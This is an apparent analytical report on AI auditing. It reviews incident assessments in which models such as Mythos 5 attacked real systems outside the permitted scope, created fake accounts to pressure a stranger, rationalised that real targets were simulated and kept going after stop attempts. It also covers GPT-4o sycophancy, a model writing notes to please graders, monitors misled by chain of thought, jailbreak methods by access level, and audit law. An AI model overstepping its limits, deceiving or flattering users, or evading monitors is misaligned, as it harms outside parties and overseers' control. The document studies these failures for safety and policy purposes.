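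Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) names two forms of misalignment: *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and *recklessness*, a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could do harm. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims in July about what Claude believed when its only evidence was what Claude said it believed.

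The research model's decision to stop was also weak evidence. When researchers reran the model from the point where it had recognised the real company, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every further ten actions gave it another 5.5% chance of stopping, half of the runs would still be going after about 120 actions. If a model that continues once tends to keep continuing, some runs might never stop.

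Another incident makes it harder to blame the misconfiguration, because the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a similar exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions outside the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the owner into accepting it.

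### Why the audits gave no warning

Anthropic's audits had found milder versions of both faults. In a simulated business, for example, Claude Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical, then justified it and fixed prices anyway. But Anthropic says its pre-release audits did not lead it to expect misalignment this severe. The audits had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within the permitted scope.

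It has since built a test in which another AI system simulates the internet. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. At a rate of 82%, an auditor who ran the test three times would have a 0.6% chance of missing the behaviour.

Testing more runs of the usual kind would have been far less effective. Anthropic reported six runs in July, about one in every 23,500 it had searched. At that rate, an audit of 2,100 runs would have about a 9% chance of including at least one. A failure that is very rare across all tests can be very common in one situation, so choosing the right situation can matter more than running more tests.

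The 82% figure may overstate the danger in ordinary use. The AI system that ran the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often such conditions arise outside tests. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning also treated the environment, or at least the people in it, as fake, which was correct in these tests.

Anthropic had one small warning before the release. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, and only one had practised on tasks that reward a model for accepting that it can't finish them. The version without this practice did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Staff found that version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now calls removing these tasks a mistake. A version of Mythos 5 that it later trained on more of them averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning,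 compared with 4.1 for the released model, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better.

Before release, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find out what the model could do. This outside check did not test what the model would do when it had no permitted way to finish a task.

### What each method showed about Mythos 5

Mythos 5's chain of thought, the reasoning it wrote before each action, mostly supported the explanation Anthropic gave in July. The model described what it found as part of a simulation in 72% of cases and did not address whether it was real in 27%. It clearly identified what it found as real in only three cases, or about 1%. In one of these, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then decided that it was probably in a simulation.

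Researchers then showed the same evidence to fresh copies of Mythos 5, one piece at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the copies had to classify the evidence and the original model could ignore the question. But when the original did classify it, it almost always chose "simulated". The model could therefore recognise evidence of real systems, but something about the original's situation changed its interpretation.

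The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. It acknowledged this in up to 88% of answers soon after committing to publish the package, but the rate fell to near zero hundreds of actions later. It admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when told that they were private and in 13% otherwise. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time.

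To find out what caused the behaviour, the researchers edited the transcript and reran the model from that point, a method called *resampling*. Just before the model committed to its plan, they added signs that the internet was real. This raised the share of runs in which the model stated that it was real from about 11% to 88%, but the model still took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of runs, much as before. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet always stopped it from publishing the package by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish it in 22% of runs.

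A reminder of which systems were in scope worked best when it was recent. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, 55% after it had taken one more turn, and 40% after three. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Any test of whether a model follows a rule can therefore depend on how recently the model read the rule. If the hospital's auditor starts a new conversation for each prescription, the rule about maximum doses is always recent, and the model may follow it much more often than it does when the hospital runs a whole night shift in one conversation.

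AISI found an even larger gap between what Mythos 5 said and what it did. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary of earlier work that the model used to continue its task. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the project's owner was a real person with no connection to the exercise. About four were enough for the model to usually say, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it still attacked in every run they observed with all 16. Even when they added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

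Five of the six models that Järviniemi and colleagues tested besides Mythos 5, including two from OpenAI, also often attacked in situations where they said that doing so would harm real people. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, but its reasoning suggests that this may be partly because it was more aware that it might be in an alignment test.

### What the interpretability tools added

Anthropic used two tools to look for doubts that Mythos 5 hadn't written down. The first measures how closely the model's activations resemble those that usually come just before a given word. Patterns for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" appeared at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control text. The second, the natural language autoencoder, describes activations in sentences. The model's reasoning called the environment simulated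 for 234 actions, and 44 of these (19%) had descriptions of it as real.

These results fit the idea that the model had unspoken doubts, but Anthropic considers them inconclusive on their own. The tool that writes descriptions can invent details, and if it invented a doubt in 19% of the cases where the model had none, the model may have had no doubts at all. The activations also contain information about what the model has just read, and the web pages were real, so a description that calls a page real may reflect the page's content rather than a hidden belief.

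The researchers also examined 2,430 answers in which the model said that its actions were harmless and its environment was simulated. In 103 of them (4%), the descriptions repeatedly suggested that the model was rationalising, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that this phrase may simply describe the text, since the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated and probably would have continued.

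The researchers examined 210 answers in which the internal research model said it wouldn't attack a real target but continued anyway. They found a stable sign of rationalisation in ten of them, and in none of the answers in which the model treated the target as real and stopped. This is the right kind of control, but it needs to be large. If the comparison included only 15 answers, a tool that flagged 5% of such answers would still flag none of the 15 about half the time.

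Anthropic says it trusts the chain of thought and the answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It trusts resampling and interpretability less, because both are sensitive to how researchers set them up. But it trusts comparisons between conditions, such as those in the resampling experiments, more than any single percentage from an AI grader.

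This order of trust is a little surprising, because the chain of thought had misled both people and a monitor, an AI system that reviews transcripts for dangerous behaviour. Anthropic had based its July claim about what Claude believed on the chain of thought. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident when the chain of thought was included, and about 50% when researchers removed it.

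The clearest evidence of biased reasoning came from showing Mythos 5 the same facts in different contexts, which didn't require interpreting its activations. Even proof that the model privately suspected the internet was real would have been little help by itself in predicting its behavior, because when resampled, it behaved much the same whether or not it wrote that the internet might be real.

### Whether a perfect reading of the weights would have helped

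If an auditor could read the weights well enough to answer any question about what a model would do in a described situation, they would probably have found the problem with Mythos 5 before release. They could have asked in which situations the model would attack a system that it had good reason to think was real. With ordinary tests, someone has to think of each situation first. The completeness premise failed because the developer's picture of the model left out how far it would go when it had no permitted way to finish its task.

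The auditor would still not have known that the internet connection was open, because that depends on a network in a data centre and isn't recorded in the model's weights. The reach premise therefore failed too.

Opus 4.7 had a different problem. When asked, it said in 89% of answers that its target was a real company, but in 75% it also said that it was authorised to attack. Adding evidence that the company was real barely changed how often it engaged with the company's system. A notice on the system saying that access was not permitted cut the rate from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining engagement was only reading. A stronger note from the operator cut the rate to zero.

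Opus 4.7 could distinguish real companies from fictional ones but rarely checked whether it had permission. An auditor could therefore have found the circuit that makes this distinction, described it accurately, and still drawn the wrong conclusion. This is another failure of completeness, which a perfect reading of the network would have revealed.

The early version of Opus 4.6 is the clearest example of a failure outside an audit's scope. After cutting off its own target, the model tried to give up, then tried seven more times later in the run. The stop command didn't work, so the run continued until the model had used up its token budget. An auditor might have certified that this model tries to stop when a task becomes impossible, and in this case it did. A perfect reading of the model might have shown what it would do next, but only if the auditor had thought to ask what happens when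 the stop command is broken.

The research model might also have stopped if it had been able to. When researchers gave it a working way to end the task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of finding that its target was gone. A developer could prevent this kind of accident by fixing the exercise, without learning anything more about the model. But the model would still tend to find reasons to continue, which could cause trouble elsewhere.

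### An update that users liked

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model too eager to please, a failure that involved neither hacking nor a misconfigured test. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

According to the account OpenAI published a week after the release, the update had done well in automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it trusted the evaluations and the users over the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

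OpenAI thought that several changes to training, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, had combined to cause the problem. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often prefer answers that agree with them, and the new reward weakened the influence of another reward that had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI didn't rely on an explanation of the model's internals, so this case doesn't directly test any of the three premises. It most resembles a failure of completeness, because the tests left out the behaviour that mattered. Unlike an open internet connection, this fault was in the weights before release and affected ordinary conversations, so a good reading of the weights should find faults of this kind.

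Even if an audit had detected the sycophancy, someone would still have had to decide that it was a fault. An auditor might have reported that the new version agreed with users more often, and OpenAI might have taken this as a sign of helpfulness, as it did with users' ratings. Once the company knew that sycophancy mattered, it could measure it without examining the model's internals. OpenAI said that such problems would be grounds to block a release, even when other measurements look good.

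### Faults outside the weights

In August and early September 2025, many users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic traced the problem to three faults in the systems that run its models and published an account of them that September.

One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. At first it affected 0.8% of that model's requests, but after a routine change to how the company distributed traffic, it affected 16% in the worst hour. Another fault sometimes gave a high probability to words that should almost never appear, so an answer in English might contain Thai or Chinese characters.

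The third fault affected how software picks the next token from the model's probabilities. To save time, the software considers only the most likely tokens. An error in a compiler, a program that translates code for the hardware, sometimes caused the software to drop the most likely token.

Suppose the hospital's model gives "warning" a probability of 98% and "safe" a probability of 2%. If the software drops the most likely token, the nurse sees "safe", even though the network computed the right answer. Even if this fault occurs at only one token in 10,000, about 2% of 200-token answers will contain at least one such error.

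This failure was entirely outside the scope of an audit of the network. The answers would still have got worse even if an auditor had had an accurate and complete explanation of every weight, and even a mathematical proof about the network. Finding the problem required testing the whole service as users received it.

Anthropic's ordinary tests didn't catch the problem either, partly because Claude often recovers well from a single mistake. The faults overlapped and affected different models at different rates, which made the complaints hard to interpret. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic responded by making its tests more sensitive and running some of them continuously on the systems that serve real users. A certificate issued before installation therefore isn't enough for the hospital, because the supplier can change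 the software around the model at any time.

### Failures that never became incidents

These cases can't show how often audits fail, because an audit that prevents a failure leaves no incident. If there are five incidents, audits missed at least five faults, but they may have caught no others or several hundred.

A few successes are public. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed during training that Mythos Preview was writing notes to a "reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that had no reviewer. The company treated this as a sign that the model was learning to please its graders, so it discarded three days of training and changed the tasks. Later that spring it suspended more than 10% of its training environments until it had fixed them. No one can know what the models would have done without these changes.

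Auditors can also find a known type of failure before release. After the summer's incidents, UK AISI built simulated hacking exercises and tried them on GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that was not yet public. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model made attacks outside the permitted scope more often than two earlier OpenAI models. But the model was so aware of being in a simulation that Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their main comparison. The same kind of test may therefore reveal less about future models.

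The known incidents also leave out failures that nobody has noticed. By the time of its July report, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations then known to be affected, and neither had detected the intrusion. Anthropic found the incidents because it had kept transcripts and had a reason to search them. Its first search missed the fourth incident because it overlooked some runs with internet access. Hacking exercises are probably overrepresented among known failures because that is where people looked.

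Outsiders would need to know which faults developers caught, as well as which they missed, to estimate how much audits reduce risk. METR's separate review of Anthropic's risk report couldn't provide this information, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the report. Anthropic has since given METR much wider access to investigate the four incidents, and says it will regularly publish, outside system cards, what it learns about its models' behaviour. Such a record would be more useful if it included the date of each test and what the developer expected to find, so that others could count the unexpected results.

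## What laws mean by an audit, and what auditors can check

People call a system "auditable" because it keeps records, because outsiders have access to it, or because that access is enough to find out whether a claim about it is true. Good records make a model easier to audit, but they don't guarantee that anyone can check a particular claim about it.

To certify a claim about a model, an auditor needs access that is good enough to test that claim. Anthropic found that its models had broken into other organisations because it had kept transcripts of its test runs, but those organisations couldn't read the transcripts. In AuditBench, the AI investigator had tools for reading the models' activations, yet it often failed to find the behaviours planted in them.

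Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, writes that an audit can examine a model, a product built on it, or the way a company governs its systems, and that the auditor needs access suited to the subject. For example, an auditor needs the weights to find out whether retraining would remove a model's safeguards, but needs documents and interviews to find out whether managers ignored a warning.

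### What each level of access allows

The usual vocabulary comes from Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to the auditor's own prompts | Run test sets and try jailbreaks |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next token | Use that information to guide attacks |
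| De facto white-box | The right to run any computation on the model, without copying its weights | Use probes, interventions, gradients and retraining |
| White-box | The weights themselves | All of the above, and keep a copy |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, documents and the developer's own test results | Check the developer's methods and choose tests it left out |

A *gradient* measures how much the output would change with a small change in the input or the activations. An auditor with black-box access has to search for a jailbreak largely by trial and error, while an auditor with gradients can see which changes bring the model closer to failing. Gradient-based attacks often produce gibberish that no person would think to type. They can also work on models the attacker can't see inside. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were gibberish prompts that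 researchers had developed on open models.

Casper and colleagues also argue that understanding a model's mechanisms can provide evidence that a failure won't happen, whereas queries can only reveal failures. For example, an auditor with black-box access can check whether a model panders to users' politics only by looking for examples of pandering. White-box access also lets the auditor test whether any classifier can tell from the model's activations if the user is conservative or liberal. If none can, the model has no information about the user's politics to pander to.

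This is a good argument when it applies, but it rarely will. A capable model usually represents what it has just read. If a note mentions a senior consultant, the hospital's auditor will probably find "senior consultant" in the activations whether or not that information affects the warning. Even if one classifier doesn't find it, a better one might.

The most practical benefit of deeper access may be that auditors can retrain the model. In the sandbagging game at the UK's AI Security Institute, the auditors brought out one model's hidden ability only once they could train it.

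Developers' worry that auditors will leak their weights is a weak reason to limit auditors to queries. With de facto white-box access, auditors can use nearly every technique on the list through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Making that interface both flexible and secure is still an open problem, but auditors can instead work at the developer's site. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities.

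Auditors still need to query a model even when they can inspect its internals. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) calls black-box access the necessary minimum because it provides concrete evidence about the system people will use. An auditor who had only Claude's weights in 2025 could not have found the compiler error that sometimes dropped the most likely token.

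Black-box audit results may not match the system's behaviour in practice, although Cen and Alur call the match guaranteed. In August 2026 the nonprofit lab Transluce found that leading models answered differently depending on who they inferred was asking, as Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026). Their answers tended to be more cautious when they inferred that the user worked for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but newer models' written reasoning no longer shows that they have recognised the person.

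### What four laws require

None of the main laws on advanced AI requires a developer to explain what happens inside a model.

| Law | Independent audit | Evidence about internals |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 (transparency and human oversight) | For some high-risk systems | Not required, but an outside assessor can sometimes demand access to the trained model |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (models with systemic risk) | Not required by the article | Not required, but the European Commission can request technical access |
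| California, SB 53 | Not required | Not required |
| New York, RAISE Act | Not required | Not required |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Every year from 2028 | Not mentioned, but the auditor gets whatever is "reasonably necessary" |

Articles 13 and 14 of the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Developers must make these systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output, and the people who oversee them must be able to "correctly interpret" that output. Seth and Sankarapu point out that the Act sets no standard for how accurate an interpretation must be and no method for checking it. A developer could offer a saliency map as an interpretation, although some saliency maps look just as plausible when the network's weights are random.

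Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate the models, document attempts to make them misbehave, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A developer can do all of this without examining activations.

The Act does allow some inspection of a model's internals. The Commission can request access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. For some high-risk systems, an outside assessor can demand the trained model and its relevant parameters, but only after other reasonable ways of checking have failed. Neither power comes with a standard for what the inspection should establish.

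California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements. The law firm Akerman notes that neither state yet has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework.

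### The audit in Illinois

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law as closely following the other two laws, with a mandatory audit as its most notable addition. According to DLA Piper (2026), no other AI law in the United States requires a third-party audit, though a draft federal bill would create licensed auditing organisations and Virginia has ordered a study of the idea.

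The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires some developers to hire an auditor each year. The rule applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Neither the developer nor the auditor can have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the audit's result.

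The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law's rules on frameworks and transparency. Suppose a developer's framework promises to test each new model for help with biological weapons and to add safeguards if it scores above 20%. The auditor can confirm that the developer ran the test, that the model scored 12%, and that the developer released it as the framework allows. The developer has complied even if the test is poor and the model could help someone build a biological weapon.

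Audits could still cover interpretability if developers promise to use it, because the law requires developers to comply with their own frameworks. Suppose a developer promised in its framework to hold back any model that misbehaves much more when researchers suppress its internal signs of being tested. The auditor would then have to check that the developer had run the experiment and acted on the result. But the developer would have taken on a legal duty that its competitors could avoid by promising less.

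The law entitles the auditor to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit. It mentions model weights mainly as something to protect from theft, and doesn't mention activations. A developer could argue that an auditor doesn't need the weights to check whether the company followed its procedures. The developer can also restrict note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises.

The audit report must describe the auditor's methods and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed. Casper and colleagues recommend this disclosure because nobody can interpret an audit result without knowing what access the auditor had. The developer must publish the report within 30 days, with redactions where needed to protect trade secrets or security.

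The lead auditor also signs the report, "certifying the results of the audit". From 2028, Illinois will produce signed reports on leading AI models that certify compliance, although they will look like safety certificates. The reports will not state the probability that a model fails.

This law does not cover the hospital's concern. Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The risk must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. A dose checker that harmed patients one at a time would not qualify, even if it harmed more than 50 in total.

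### A survey of 21 rules

In their May 2026 paper, Seth and Sankarapu compared 21 laws, guidelines and company frameworks to see whether outsiders could verify the safety claims involved. They call a claim *fragile*, whether or not it is true, if an independent party can't check it reproducibly under comparable conditions or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support it.

For each set of rules, they estimated

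- *A*, the level of access that the accepted evidence assumes;
- *V*, the level that independent evaluators routinely get.

They define the *audit gap* as the distance between *V* and *A*. A rule is green if *V* is at least as high as *A*, amber if a secure access arrangement could close the gap, and red if closing it would take access that evaluators don't have at scale. They rated 16 of the 21 rules amber and three red, and left one unrated. Only Singapore's AI Verify was partly green, because it mostly requires things that testers can measure, such as resistance to specified changes in the input.

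Both authors work for a company, Lexsi Labs, and their research promotes interpretability as a source of evidence for regulators, which is a reason to check their ratings. The rating for California's SB 53 is poorly supported. They list its accepted evidence as behavioural tests plus documents, the same as for Article 55 of the EU's AI Act. By their own rule the two should get the same colour, but they rate SB 53 red and Article 55 amber.

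Seth and Sankarapu's explanation is that behavioural tests and documents can't show that a model has no hidden objectives. That is true, but it applies equally to Article 55. SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risks and publish a summary, not to prove that hidden objectives are absent. Seth and Sankarapu infer that the summary is meaningful only if such proof is possible. They also write that SB 53 has no civil penalties, but the law lets California fine large developers up to $1 million per violation.

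They checked only four of the 21 rules against the legal texts and acknowledge that others may disagree with borderline ratings, so the colours are a poor guide to which law is stricter. Their broader complaint is stronger, because readers can easily mistake a published risk assessment for proof of something its evidence can't establish.

They propose a voluntary pilot to supply better evidence. A developer would make a narrow claim, such as that its model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons. The developer would support the claim with a probe, an experiment that swaps activations, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An independent verifier would repeat all three inside secure hardware, with pass marks fixed beforehand, and publish the result even if negative.

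Seth and Sankarapu suggest a pass mark of 0.95 for the probe, which means that it gives an example with the property a higher score than one without it 95% of the time. They base this on an earlier study whose probes did better, flagging 95–99% of deceptive answers and 1% of honest ones.

If one answer in a thousand is deceptive, 100,000 answers will include about 100 deceptive ones. A probe with a 95% detection rate would catch 95 of these and miss five, or 50 per million answers. It would also flag about 1,000 honest answers, so only about 9% of the answers it flagged would be deceptive. The probe could be very useful for choosing which answers a person should read, but it would be far from meeting the hospital's standard.

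Secure hardware can run this kind of test on models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but running it on the largest models is still too expensive. Seth and Sankarapu also concede that a developer could train a model to pass the probe without making it safer. They hope that three different kinds of evidence would be harder to game than one.

### How aviation does it

Aircraft software is a useful comparison because it has a long safety record, and nobody certifies it just by reading the code. Engineers first list the functions of the whole aircraft, work out what would happen if each one failed, and set stricter requirements for software whose failure could be catastrophic. They also add backups so that no single fault can bring the aircraft down.

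DO-178C, the industry's main standard, sets 71 objectives for the most critical software. Many concern *traceability*, a documented link from each requirement for the system to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. The links also run from code back to requirements, so the developer has to justify or remove any code that has no requirement behind it. Testers must also show that every condition in the code can by itself change the decision it belongs to, which helps expose code that the tests never exercised properly.

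Aviation addresses the completeness premise through traceability. Every line of code is supposed to have a stated purpose, so an inspector can look for functions that nobody asked for. A neural network's weights have no recorded purposes, so an auditor can't pick out the ones that shouldn't be there.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has therefore written separate guidance for machine learning, which is not yet binding law. In its 2024 edition, it asks developers to

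- define the exact conditions in which the system will operate;
- show that the training and test data represent those conditions;
- estimate how well the measured performance will carry over to new data;
- monitor the system in use, including whether its inputs stay within the defined conditions;
- give pilots, engineers and accident investigators the explanations that each of them needs.

The guidance assumes that the model's weights stay fixed after approval, and it doesn't require anyone to explain what each weight does. Explanations help people use and investigate the system, while most of the assurance comes from the data, the tests and the limits on use.

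The hospital could follow this approach fairly closely. It could restrict the dose checker to typed prescriptions for a fixed list of drugs, send all other prescriptions to a pharmacist, and test the checker on a representative sample. It could also refuse untested updates. A company that sells a general-purpose chatbot couldn't complete the first step, because it can't list the conditions in which people will use the chatbot. Seth and Sankarapu make the related point that aviation's methods work partly because physics limits what an aircraft can encounter.

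Even aviation's process fails if it relies on wrong assumptions about the whole system. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after faulty sensor readings made flight software repeatedly push the nose down. The software worked as specified, but Boeing had wrongly assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it quickly.

### METR's access to Anthropic

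AI has no equivalent of an aviation regulator whose inspectors know a manufacturer's work from the inside. In September 2026, Amodei called for AI companies to host outside evaluators, which would be closer to this. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, which had reviewed its risk reports. Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand a company's systems as well as the company itself does. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools.

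METR had been working inside Anthropic since August on the narrower question of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. METR studied benchmark results and records of computing power, staffing and AI use.

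This work shows the value of outside-the-box access. Anthropic's public risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR could check the public wording because it had read the private document, and examining the model's weights would not have helped.

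But METR's readers can't check METR in the same way. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that it had made redactions at Anthropic's request and list the kinds of evidence missing, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

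Amodei says that Anthropic can't redact a finding just because it is unfavourable. The mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that letting a company reserve any right to redact already concedes too much. Chiodo also warns that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with a company's staff may find it hard to criticise them. Yet he thinks auditors mainly need access to people, since a million documents can be as useless as none. A company can hardly give auditors that access without some of the closeness that worries him.

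It is also unclear whether METR's work counts as an audit. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR wrote that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight. Its 2026 reviews examine whether Anthropic's risk estimates are right. That is a harder and more useful question than whether the company followed its procedures, which is all that Illinois will require auditors to check.

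Employee-like access could eventually let METR repeat Anthropic's experiments on activations, including the controls. Repeating them would expose careless work or selective reporting, but it would not make a probe or an autoencoder more accurate than it is when Anthropic's own researchers use it.
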